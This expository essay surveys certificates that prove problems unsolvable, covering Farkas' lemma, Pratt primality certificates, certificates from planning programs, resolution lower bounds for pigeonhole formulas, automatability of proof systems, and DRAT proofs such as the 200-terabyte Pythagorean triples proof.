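One proof of the lemma eliminates the unknowns one at a time. In the example, 2x + y ≥ 9 requires x ≥ (9 − y)/2, while x can be at most 3. Such an x exists only if (9 − y)/2 ≤ 3, which means y ≥ 3. But the system also requires y ≤ 2, so it has no solution. Each elimination only multiplies inequalities by positive numbers and adds them, so we can keep track of the multipliers. This procedure can generate a huge number of inequalities, but the certificate can always be short. For a system with n unknowns, at most n + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero, and the number of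 digits they need is polynomial in the size of the system.

Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Suppose we want to maximize 2x + y with x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2. The point x = 3, y = 2 meets both conditions and gives 8, so 8 is possible. Adding twice the first condition to the second gives 2x + y ≤ 8, so the multipliers 2 and 1 prove that nothing above 8 is possible. Together, the point and the multipliers prove that the maximum is 8.

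Suppose the original problem is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where c lists the coefficients of the expression being maximized. Its dual is to minimize bᵀu over all non-negative multipliers u with uᵀA = cᵀ. Every permitted u gives an upper bound on cᵀx, since cᵀx = uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb. Duality guarantees that if the original problem has a maximum, the smallest of these upper bounds equals it. A program that reports a maximum can therefore output both x and u, and the verifier only has to check that both are permitted and that cᵀx = bᵀu.

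These certificates depend on allowing the unknowns to be fractions. In the sum problem with eight numbers, no subset reaches 148. We can represent a subset by eight unknowns, each either 0 or 1. But if the unknowns can take any value between 0 and 1, then all of 95 plus 53/79 of 79 makes exactly 148. This relaxed system has a solution, so no multipliers can refute it, and the lemma does not provide certificates for unreachable sums.

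Researchers also use such proofs to check AI systems. Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, produces proofs, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to give stronger independent guarantees for them. The paper lists Farkas' lemma among its keywords.

### Counting the nodes that can be reached

Suppose now that a verifier can store only a few numbers. It can look up whether one node of a network links to another, and it reads a certificate once from beginning to end. We can prove to this verifier that a node is reachable by giving it a path, because it needs to remember only its current place on the path. Proving that a node is unreachable looks harder. If we list all the reachable nodes, the verifier cannot store the list, so it is not clear how it would notice that we had left one out.

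In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently found a solution, which is to count the reachable nodes before listing them. Number the nodes from 1 to n, and write c(k) for the number of nodes that lie within k steps of the start. Only the start itself lies within zero steps, so c(0) = 1. Once the verifier knows c(k), the certificate goes through all n nodes and proves for each node v whether it lies within k + 1 steps:

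- If v does, the certificate contains a path to v of at most k + 1 steps.
- If v does not, the certificate lists every node within k steps in increasing order, with a path to each. The verifier checks the paths, checks that there are exactly c(k) nodes on the list, and confirms that none of them is v or links to v.

The count prevents cheating in the list. If we leave out a node, the list is too short. We cannot fill the gap by repeating a node, because the numbers must increase, or by adding a node that lies further away, because no short enough path leads to it. The verifier counts the nodes that lie within k + 1 steps to get c(k + 1). It can then discard c(k) and go on to the next layer.

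After n − 1 layers the count includes every reachable node, because each one can be reached by a path that visits no node twice. The certificate then lists all the reachable nodes one last time, and the verifier confirms that the target is not among them.

Suppose a graph has four nodes, with links from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 3, and we want to show that node 4 is unreachable from node 1. If c(k) is the number of nodes within k steps of node 1, counting node 1 itself, then c(0) = 1, c(1) = 2, c(2) = 3 and c(3) = 3. To prove that node 4 is not within two steps, the certificate lists the nodes within one step, which are 1 and 2, and neither links to 4. If it listed only node 1, the verifier would reject it because c(1) = 2.

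For a network of a million nodes, the verifier needs to store only about ten numbers of 20 bits each. The theorem saves memory but not time, because the certificate can have on the order of n⁴ entries, and a computer with enough memory could search the whole network much faster than it could read the certificate. In a planning task with 100 yes-or-no variables, the network can have 2¹⁰⁰ nodes. The verifier would need only a few thousand bits of memory, but the certificate could be far too long to write down.

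### Problems with short certificates for both answers

A system of linear inequalities has a short certificate whether or not it has a solution. The certificate is the solution itself if there is one, and otherwise the multipliers from Farkas' lemma, which show that none exists. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is therefore in both NP and coNP.

So is the question of whether a number is prime. For a composite number, any divisor other than 1 and the number itself is a certificate. For primes, Vaughan Pratt described one in 1975. To certify that n is prime, it supplies a number a and the prime factors of n − 1. The verifier checks two things:

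- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n.
- For every prime factor q of n − 1, a raised to the power (n − 1)/q leaves some other remainder.

For n = 19, the certificate is a = 2 together with 18 = 2 × 3². Dividing 2⁹ = 512 by 19 leaves remainder 18, and dividing 2⁶ = 64 by 19 leaves 7. Squaring 18 gives 324, which leaves 1, so 2¹⁸ passes the first check. These checks prove that the powers of 2 run through 18 different remainders before they repeat. None of these remainders can share a factor greater than 1 with 19. Since there are 18 of them, they must be all the numbers from 1 to 18, so no number from 2 to 18 divides 19.

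The verifier must also check that the supplied factors are prime. Suppose someone claims that 85 is prime and offers a = 4 with the "prime factorization" 84 = 6 × 14. The number 4⁸⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 85, while 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ both leave 16. These values pass every other check, although 85 = 5 × 17. To prevent this, Pratt's certificate includes a smaller certificate of the same kind for each factor, and so on down to 2. A certificate for 229, for example, uses a = 6 and 228 = 2² × 3 × 19, followed by certificates for 19 and 3. The total length of all these certificates in bits is at most proportional to the square of the length of n.

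In both cases the certificates came decades before the polynomial-time algorithms. Farkas published his lemma in 1902, and Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979. Pratt's certificates date from 1975, and Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality in 2002. These cases may suggest that a problem with short certificates for both answers probably has a fast algorithm, which someone will eventually find.

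Two cases are weak support for this, and we remember them partly because the algorithms were found. Factoring, in its yes-or-no form, also has short certificates for both answers, and no published polynomial-time algorithm solves it. We should also expect such exceptions if certain one-way functions exist. Suppose f is a one-way function that never gives the same output for two inputs of the same length. Given an output y, the question is whether the input that produced it begins with a 1. That input certifies the answer either way, because a verifier can check that f maps it to y and then read its first digit. But an algorithm that quickly answered this question for every digit would reconstruct the input and so reverse f.

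A problem with certificates for both answers is probably not among the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete. If an NP-complete problem had certificates for both answers, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt.

A fast algorithm can answer a question without producing the kind of certificate already known for it. Building Pratt's certificate for a large prime n requires factoring n − 1, which can be much harder than testing whether n is prime. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Joe Kilian described a different kind of certificate, based on elliptic curves, that programs can produce far more easily for large primes.

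### What a planner has to record

When a planning program outputs a plan, other programs can check it and routinely do, but when it reports that no plan exists, there is usually nothing to check. The first international competition for proving planning tasks unsolvable therefore disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks if it wrongly reported one as unsolvable. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the organizers wanted to discourage guessing.

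To produce a certificate, the planner has to save what it works out during its search. If it explores every reachable state, it can save the set of those states, which is inductive, as a decision diagram. Most planners avoid exploring every state by using heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. Some heuristics can also show that a state is a dead end from which no plan leads to the goal. The planner then records the states it explored, together with a small inductive set for each dead end it skipped.

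The verifier treats these records as pieces of one large set. One piece must contain the starting state, and no piece may contain a goal state. For each piece and each action, the verifier looks for a single piece that contains all the resulting states. It therefore doesn't need to merge the pieces into one description, which might be too large to handle.

Eriksson and colleagues added this kind of recording to the planner Fast Downward and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks, allowing the planner 30 minutes per task and the verifier 4 hours. With hmax, a heuristic computed as if actions never made facts false, the planner produced certificates for 64% of the tasks it could prove unsolvable without recording. The verifier confirmed 90% of those certificates. With merge-and-shrink, a heuristic that treats groups of similar states as one, the corresponding figure was 86%, and the verifier confirmed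 81% of the certificates. The verifier ran out of time or memory on the remaining certificates.

### From one large set to a proof in steps

Different heuristics need different formats, and the 2017 certificates could not mix them within a single certificate. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, replaced the single set with a step-by-step proof. They call a state dead if no plan passes through it, either because it cannot be reached from the start or because the goal cannot be reached from it. If the start state is dead, or all the goal states are, the task has no plan.

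Under one of their rules, a set of states S is dead if every action from S leads either back into S or into a set already known to be dead, and any goal states in S are also known to be dead. When that other dead set is empty and S contains no goal states, this is the argument for an inductive set. Because each step can use dead sets from earlier steps, a proof can combine what different heuristics have found.

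The verifier first tests the basic facts about the task, such as whether one set contains another or whether every action from S ends where the proof claims. It then checks that each later step applies one of the fixed rules to statements already on its list. For this second check, it only has to look up text and doesn't need to reason about what the sets contain.

The table shows how many of 697 unsolvable tasks each method handled in the 2018 experiments. A dash means Eriksson and colleagues report no inductive certificates for that method.

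| Planning method | Proved unsolvable without recording | Inductive certificates: produced / confirmed | Stepwise proofs: produced / confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 211 | 135 / 125 | 168 / 167 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 230 | 200 / 163 | 191 / 184 |
| h², which considers pairs of facts | 183 | – | 177 / 177 |
| Merge-and-shrink and h² together | 204 | – | 199 / 195 |
| Search that learns from dead ends | 385 | – | 386 / 383 |

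The verifier confirmed nearly every stepwise proof that a planner produced. For hmax, about a fifth of the tasks that the planner could solve on its own ended without a confirmed proof, mostly because recording took too much time or memory. With merge-and-shrink, the planner produced fewer stepwise proofs than inductive certificates, but more of them passed. The proofs were also often much smaller. In the most extreme case, the proof took 60 KiB and the inductive certificate took 19.2 GiB, over 300,000 times as much.

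The checks also showed that one planner, the search that learns from dead ends, did not match its published description. The verifier at first rejected proofs from this planner in two groups of tasks. The program used a stronger heuristic than the one described, so the proofs left out facts that the program had relied on. Once the researchers added those facts, the verifier accepted the proofs, confirming that the tasks were unsolvable.

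The verifier is a C++ program and may itself contain errors. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (2026), a thesis on these two certificate systems, argues that a formally verified version would be useful. A formally verified program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and another program has checked that proof.

### When actions take time

In temporal planning, actions have durations and can overlap. Panjkovic, Micheli and Cimatti point out in *Deciding Unsolvability in Temporal Planning under Action Non-Self-Overlapping* that most research in this area concerns algorithms for finding plans, and that these algorithms may run forever if no plan exists.

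Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, combine verified and unverified programs to certify that such problems are unsolvable. A verified program translates the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. TChecker, a fast but unverified program, then explores the network. If it finds that the network cannot reach its goal, it outputs a certificate, which a verified checker examines.

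If the translation is wrong, a certificate about the automata might prove nothing about the original task. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that every valid plan for the task corresponds to a run of the automata that reaches the goal, so if there is no such run, there is no plan. Their translation also allows some runs that correspond to no valid plan, because it checks certain numerical conditions only at the beginning and end of an action. These extra runs can prevent the system from recognizing that a task is unsolvable, but they can never make a solvable task look unsolvable.

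Mistakes in TChecker do not endanger the result, because a faulty certificate would fail the check. The guarantee still depends on a few unverified parts, including the program that reads the task and the one that fills in its concrete objects.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wang and Abdulaziz report that the system certified 75 of 397 unsolvable tasks within limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per task. It ran out of time on 176 tasks and out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on the remaining 11. The best unverified program in the comparison, nuXmv, reported 146 tasks as unsolvable.

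In one group of tasks in the tests, a very short proof shows that the goal cannot be reached, but these programs do not find it easily. Someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. In one version, a match burns for 5 seconds, mending a fuse takes 2, and the person has only one free hand. Each match therefore gives enough light to mend at most two fuses, so m matches are not enough for f fuses if 2m < f, as with one match and three fuses.

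That argument fits in a sentence, but the system's certificates grow quickly. Those for the second and third tasks in the group were each less than a megabyte, and the one for the fourth was 835 megabytes. According to Wang and Abdulaziz, nuXmv, which specifically looks for inductive properties, also struggled to find 2m < f. They add that certificates for most planning formalisms can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP equals PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory).

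### Convincing without explaining

The parity argument for the 15-puzzle proves that the goal is unreachable, and a reader who follows it also understands why. A decision diagram that takes up gigabytes can prove just as much to a machine, but a person learns almost nothing from it. Eriksson and colleagues made this complaint about their own inductive certificates in 2018. When a planner produced an invalid one, it was hard to find a reason for the failure small enough for a person to understand. Their stepwise proofs at least show which step fails.

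Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) object in *Why Couldn't You do that?* that even these proofs serve automatic verification, not human understanding. In their example, a passenger asks for one taxi for herself and three friends and is told that this is impossible. A useful answer would be that a new city rule limits taxis to two passengers.

To explain why a task is unsolvable, researchers can first remove details until it becomes solvable. A program can then find subgoals that every plan for the simplified task must achieve, such as having three passengers in the taxi at once. The program restores just enough detail to make the task unsolvable again and reports the first subgoal that has become unreachable.

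Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend the idea to systems in which quantities such as battery charge change continuously. In their example, a rover on a 5 × 5 grid must collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14, then drive to its base. Mountains and craters block some cells, and slopes use extra charge. Every route must pass through cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. Cell 13 is the first of these that the rover cannot reach with 10 units of charge, and their program gives this as the explanation.

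An engineer can learn from this where the plan fails, and perhaps that a larger battery would help. But "the rover cannot reach cell 13" is also a claim that a goal cannot be reached. Sarwar and Ray establish it with a program that considers plans only up to a fixed number of actions. An engineer who doubts the answer has a smaller claim to check, but would still need a certificate for it.

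## Why do solvers miss short proofs that exist?

One match gives enough light to mend only two fuses, so it is not enough for three. The programs that Wang and Abdulaziz tested had trouble with tasks of this kind, even though the proof fits in a sentence. A program can miss such a proof because its reasoning rules allow no short proof, although other rules do, or because its search fails to find a short proof that its rules allow.

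De Rezende explains in *Automating Tree-Like Resolution in Time n^o(log n) Is ETH-Hard* (2021) that the P versus NP question has two parts. The first is whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability. The second is whether an algorithm can find short proofs quickly when they exist. A "no" to either would prove P ≠ NP.

### Resolution

A proof system is a fixed set of rules for writing proofs that a machine can check in polynomial time. Most programs for the satisfiability problem, known as SAT solvers, reason by resolution, a proof system with essentially one rule. Take two clauses from the small formula with variables a, b and c that illustrated SAT earlier:

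- not b, or c
- not a, or not c

If c is true, a must be false, and if c is false, b must be false. Either way, "not a, or not b" holds, so resolution lets us add it as a new clause. In general, when one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, resolution removes the variable and its negation and joins what remains into a new clause. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, we continue until we reach the empty clause, which lists no conditions and so can never hold. This derivation is called a refutation, and its length is the number of clauses it contains.

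Resolution is complete, since every unsatisfiable formula with n variables has a refutation of at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 clauses. One can be constructed by finding, for each of the 2ⁿ assignments, a clause it violates, and then merging the results in pairs. The interesting question is whether a much shorter refutation exists.

A solver normally starts by guessing the value of a variable. With the same small formula, it might set a to true, which leads to a contradiction, as before. The solver then resolves the two clauses above on c, resolves the result with "not a, or b" on b, and obtains "not a". It keeps this clause so that it never sets a to true again.

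Every clause a solver learns in this way follows from a few resolution steps, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, the record of the run is a resolution refutation. Solvers also use other techniques, mostly to simplify a formula before the search. But a solver that uses only resolution cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest resolution refutation, however well it guesses.

### The pigeonhole formulas

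Suppose n + 1 pigeons have to fit into n holes, with at most one pigeon in each. Number the pigeons from 0 to n and the holes from 1 to n, and let the variable x(p, h) mean that pigeon p is in hole h. The formula has two kinds of clauses:

- For every pigeon p: x(p, 1) or x(p, 2) or … or x(p, n).
- For every hole h and every two pigeons p and q: not x(p, h), or not x(q, h).

The pigeonhole formula for 11 pigeons and 10 holes has 110 variables and 561 clauses. A child can see by counting that no arrangement gives every pigeon its own hole. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of these formulas has exponential length. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) explains that leading solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat essentially search only for resolution proofs here, so they need exponential time.

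Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later simplified Haken's argument. They consider only the assignments that come closest to working, where n pigeons fill the n holes and one pigeon is left over. For these assignments, "pigeon p is not in hole h" means the same as "another pigeon is in hole h", so we can rewrite every clause without "not". They then count how many of the n + 1 "pigeon p has a hole" clauses we need to derive each clause. The count is at most one for a starting clause and n + 1 for the empty clause. When a resolution step derives a clause from two others, the new clause's count is at most the sum of theirs, so some clause in the proof must have a count between a third and two thirds of n + 1. Any such clause must list at least about 2n²/9 pairs of a pigeon and a hole.

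Every refutation therefore contains a very wide clause. Suppose we place one pigeon in one hole, choosing the pair that appears in the most wide clauses. This makes a fixed fraction of the wide clauses true, so they drop out and leave a refutation for one pigeon and one hole fewer. If the original refutation had few wide clauses, repeating this step would soon remove them all. But enough pigeons would remain that the remaining refutation would still need a wide clause, which is a contradiction. So the original refutation must contain exponentially many wide clauses.

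We can count if we write 1 for true and 0 for false and reason with inequalities. The variables for each of the n + 1 pigeons add up to at least 1, so all the variables together add up to at least n + 1. The variables for each of the n holes add up to at most 1, so the same total is at most n, which is a contradiction. Adding the inequalities in this way gives a certificate of the kind in Farkas' lemma, with every multiplier equal to 1.

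The formula, however, states the limit on each hole only for pairs of pigeons. For three pigeons and one hole, with variables x, y and z, it gives x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. Adding these and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, and since the total is a whole number, it is at most 1. Repeating this step with more pigeons extends the limit to all of them. Cutting planes, the proof system that adds this rounding rule to linear inequalities, has polynomial-size proofs for all the pigeonhole formulas. But Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that some other unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long cutting-planes proofs.

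### Cook's extra variables

Resolution also has short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas if a proof may introduce new variables as abbreviations. The extension rule lets us define a new variable as, for example, "a and b". We write the definition as clauses, and resolution can then use the variable like any other. Stephen Cook used this rule in 1976 to write polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole formulas.

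Cook's proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. If some other pigeon is in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon leaves free. With 4 pigeons and 3 holes, suppose pigeon 3 is in hole 1 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3. After we remove pigeon 3 and hole 3, pigeon 2 moves to hole 1. A new variable y(p, h) describes where each pigeon is after this move, for p < n and h < n:

y(p, h) is true exactly when x(p, h) is true, or when x(n, h) and x(p, n) are both true.

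The proof must next show that the new variables meet the conditions for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Every remaining pigeon still has a hole, because a pigeon that was in hole n takes the place of pigeon n, which must have been in a different hole. No two pigeons end up in the same hole h. If neither moved, they were both in hole h already. If only one moved, the other was already in hole h with pigeon n. If both moved, they were both in hole n. The original clauses forbid all of these cases, and resolution can work through them in a few steps.

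After n − 1 rounds only two pigeons and one hole remain, and three clauses give the contradiction. Each round takes on the order of n³ clauses, so the total is on the order of n⁴. The proof is short because the new variables let a single clause refer to a complicated fact about the old ones, which a resolution proof would otherwise have to repeat in full.

A solver that used the extension rule would have to choose which abbreviations to introduce from an unlimited supply. *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (2019) notes that there are no broadly applicable heuristics for choosing useful ones. The rule therefore makes short proofs possible without giving a solver a way to find them.

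### Gödel's letter

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", has a proof of n symbols. Trying every string of n symbols takes exponential time. Gödel wrote that if the best machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions. They would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless.

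The question anticipated P versus NP by some fifteen years, because the problem of finding a proof of bounded length is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because the proof is itself a certificate. (The bound n has to count as part of the input's length, for example by appearing as n marks, so that "polynomial" means polynomial in n.)

Gödel's problem is as hard as any problem in NP, because a fast machine for it would also solve SAT. Any SAT formula can be turned into the statement "if a and b are different objects, then some choice of objects for the variables makes the formula true", where choosing a stands for true and anything else for false. If the formula is satisfiable, this statement has a short proof that names a satisfying choice and checks the formula clause by clause. Otherwise, the statement is not a theorem of logic and has no proof of any length.

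*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) traces the study of shortest proofs back to this letter. For resolution, Kazuo Iwama showed in 1997 that finding the length of the shortest refutation is NP-hard. But nobody using a solver needs the very shortest proof, and Iwama's result does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always finds one only slightly longer.

### Automatability

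A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds proofs in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the size of the formula and s is the length of its shortest proof in that system. The proof it finds need not be the shortest. In resolution, the algorithm may take exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas, because their shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long. Automatability therefore separates the difficulty of finding a proof from the length of the shortest one.

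Atserias and Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. They did so by turning any 3-SAT formula F into another formula G in polynomial time, with the following property, where r is the size of G and c and d are constants:

- If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of fewer than r^c clauses.
- If F is unsatisfiable, every refutation of G has more than 2^(r^(1/d)) clauses, or G has no refutation at all because it is satisfiable.

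The values of c and d can be made arbitrarily close to 1 and 2, respectively. At those limits, the two cases for a formula of a million symbols would be a million clauses and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ clauses. Even with such a large gap, it is NP-hard to tell which case holds.

The formula G encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of modest length, about 13n² lines if F has n variables. G's variables describe which conditions appear on each line of the supposed refutation and which two earlier lines that line comes from.

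If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so G is false. There is a short proof of this. An assignment that satisfies F makes at least one condition true in every starting clause. If two clauses each contain a true condition, so does any clause that resolution derives from them. Every line of a refutation would therefore contain a true condition, but the last line must be empty.

If F is unsatisfiable, it has a refutation of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lines that covers every assignment. Whether it also has one of only 13n² lines is a much harder question. Atserias and Müller show that any few lines of the supposed short refutation can look exactly like lines of the long one, so a proof whose clauses each mention only a few lines cannot derive a contradiction. To extend this to every short proof, they gave each line of the supposed refutation a switch that turns it on or off. Turning lines off at random removes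 the clauses that mention many lines, so a short proof would become one of the kind they had already excluded. They could not prove the same for the simpler formula without switches, but Michal Garlík did so soon afterwards.

An algorithm that automated resolution would let us decide whether F is satisfiable. We build G, run the algorithm for a fixed polynomial number of steps, and answer "satisfiable" if it returns a refutation. If it has not returned one by then, G has no refutation of the permitted length, and we answer "unsatisfiable".

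Someone who has a satisfying assignment for F can write down the short refutation of G immediately, because the argument follows the assignment line by line. A solver given only G has to find the refutation without that assignment. G is another planted instance, but the planted object is a proof of impossibility rather than a solution.

P ≠ NP is the weakest assumption that would suffice, since P = NP would make resolution automatable. But like other NP-hardness results, the theorem concerns the worst case, and G is an artificial formula, so the theorem doesn't imply that solvers miss short proofs for the formulas engineers give them.

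Some algorithms also do better than blind search. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson showed that if a 3-SAT formula has a short refutation, it also has one whose clauses are fairly narrow, so an algorithm can try all narrow clauses first. For a formula with n variables and a refutation of polynomial length, this takes about 2 to the power n^(1/2 + o(1)) steps, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

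The theorem also leaves open whether an algorithm could quickly find a proof in some other system whenever a short resolution refutation exists. If such an algorithm exists, resolution is called weakly automatable. The algorithm would be enough for someone who only wants a reliable answer that no solution exists. Atserias and Müller say the main problem their work leaves open is finding better evidence that resolution is not weakly automatable.

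### Which results depend on 3-SAT being slow

Atserias and Müller's reduction also rules out automating algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time, provided that NP problems have no algorithms of similar speed. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 are too slow to violate this condition. This is easy to misread because "subexponential" has two meanings. A 3-SAT algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. To violate Atserias and Müller's condition, the exponent would have to fall below every fixed positive power of n, including n^0.1 and n^0.01. As Brunner and colleagues point out, the exponent in the new algorithms is n^(1−o(1)), so it eventually exceeds even n^0.99.

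In slides on the theorem, Atserias (2023) states the subexponential corollary differently, as holding "unless ETH fails". If ETH is false, this version implies nothing, but the original still holds.

De Rezende's results concern tree-like resolution, where a proof may use each derived clause only once and must derive it again to reuse it. Beame and Pitassi had found an algorithm that automates this system in time n^O(log n), where n is now the size of the formula plus that of its smallest refutation. De Rezende proved that a substantially faster algorithm would refute ETH, so Beame and Pitassi's seemed optimal.

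For each result, the table lists what would follow if an automating algorithm of a given speed existed. In the fifth row, ε can be any number above 0 and up to 1.

| System | Speed of the automating algorithm | What would follow | Do the new 3-SAT algorithms already establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Polynomial | P = NP | No |
| Resolution | 2^((log n)^O(1)) | All NP problems have algorithms this fast | No |
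| Resolution | 2^(n^o(1)) | All NP problems have algorithms this fast | No |
| Tree-like resolution | n^o(log n) | ETH is false | Yes, if they are correct |
| Tree-like resolution | n^O((log n)^(1−ε)) | 3-SAT takes at most 2^O(n^(1−ε/2)) steps | No |
| Tree-like resolution | Polynomial | W[P] = FPT, a collapse in the theory of problems with a separate size parameter | No |

Only the fourth row no longer gives evidence against a much faster algorithm. The fifth row is nearly as strong and still does, because its consequence would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues recommend as a replacement for ETH.

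### Stronger proof systems

Textbook systems of propositional logic, called Frege systems, allow any formula as a line of a proof, while resolution allows only clauses. Extended Frege also allows abbreviations and is as strong as resolution with extension variables. No one has found a family of formulas that provably lacks short proofs in either system, and the known obstacles for both concern the search for proofs.

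In 1998 Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed that Extended Frege is not automatable if RSA encryption is secure in a suitably strong sense. The idea works for any one-way function f that never repeats an output for inputs of the same length, provided that Extended Frege has short proofs of this. To reverse f, we find each digit of the hidden input from its output y. For the first digit, we write a formula stating that some input beginning with 1 produces y. If the hidden input begins with 0, the formula has a short refutation, which we get by putting the hidden input into the proof that f never repeats an output. An automating algorithm would find a refutation in polynomial time in that case, so if it finds none within that time, the input begins with 1.

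This evidence is weaker than Atserias and Müller's, because RSA could turn out to be insecure even if P ≠ NP. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) reports that only partial results exist even for constant-depth Frege, which limits how deeply a line may nest "and" and "or". No one yet knows whether automating it is NP-hard for the clause formulas that solvers take as input. Earlier work on Extended Frege suggests that stronger systems will require new techniques.

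### How solvers record their proofs

When a SAT solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can output an assignment for anyone to check. When it reports "unsatisfiable", it writes a log that another program can check. The log is usually in the DRAT format, which the SAT Competition has used since 2014. Each line adds or deletes a clause, and the last line adds the empty clause. Deletions speed up the check by keeping the checker's list of clauses short.

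The verifier checks most added clauses by assuming that every condition in the clause is false and working out which other values are then forced. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from those already on the list.

DRAT also permits some clauses that do not follow from the list but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The solver marks one condition in the new clause. The verifier resolves the new clause on this condition with every clause that contains its negation, and each result must pass the test above. The rule is sound because if an assignment satisfies the old clauses but violates the new one, making the marked condition true satisfies them all. The definition of a new variable passes easily, since no earlier clause mentions that variable. DRAT is therefore as strong as resolution with extension variables, up to a polynomial increase in proof length.

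A DRAT log can contain a short proof of a pigeonhole formula, but the solvers that write these logs still produce exponentially long ones because they search only among resolution proofs.

Grosof and colleagues wrote a program that prints short DRAT proofs for any number of pigeons by filling in the details of a pattern that people found. They kept Cook's idea of removing one pigeon at a time but expressed "at most one pigeon per hole" more compactly, which reduced the length to about 2.5n³ clauses for large n. For n = 100, that leading term is 2.5 million.

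Other researchers have built programs that search for such proofs automatically. Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere introduced propagation redundancy (PR), which extends the DRAT rule so that a repair may change several variables at once. In the pigeonhole formula, suppose pigeon p is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole h. The two pigeons can trade places without breaking any condition, so a PR proof may add a clause that forbids the original arrangement. Once the proof contains such a clause for every h, it follows that pigeon p is not in the last hole. Repeating this for every p gives a smaller pigeonhole formula in the original variables.

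These proofs also have a length on the order of n³. They need no new variables, so a program can choose from a limited set of clauses, which makes the search easier to manage. Heule and Biere translated PR proofs into DRAT proofs of about 3.3n³ clauses. In tests, a different program, based on decision diagrams, also seems to need on the order of n³ clauses, but the constant is so large that its proofs are shorter than Cook's only when n is at least 128.

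### Two hundred terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether we can divide all the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible, because such a division exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not once 7,825 is included.

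The formula for 7,825 has one variable for each number, whose value shows which part the number is in, and two clauses for each triple. After simplification it has only 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. The DRAT proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 when compressed, while a program can check the division for 7,824 in a second.

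Instead of the full proof, the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that lists how to divide the problem into cases. Anyone can use the file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check the proof in about 16,000 more. The file is much smaller than the proof because the person checking has to repeat much of the work.

A separate team then repeated the calculation so that a formally verified checker could check the result. According to *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), solving the formula took 508 processor days and checking the result took 2,608. To make each step easy to check, the team first had to convert a log of 175 terabytes into one of 389 terabytes. LRAT, a successor to DRAT, similarly lists the earlier clauses that each step uses, so that a simple checker does not have to search for them. Checking takes polynomial time in the length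 of the proof, but it is still slow when the proof is as long as the search that produced it.

Better search made a large difference even without new rules. Heule and colleagues estimated that solving the problem with the standard way of choosing cases would take 300,000 processor hours. After they tuned those choices to the problem, it took about 35,000. This suggests that a solver's first proof can be far from the shortest one it could find, but it doesn't show how short a proof could be.

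The solutions for 7,824 partly explain why there are none for 7,825. Every solution puts 5,180 and 5,865 together in one part, and 625 and 7,800 together in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. This argument takes three lines to check once we know that every solution has this form. Heule and colleagues ask whether there is a proof that people can read or whether a gigantic division into cases is the best possible. Nobody has found a short reason why the four numbers must fall this way, or shown that none exists.

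## What happens when no short certificate exists?

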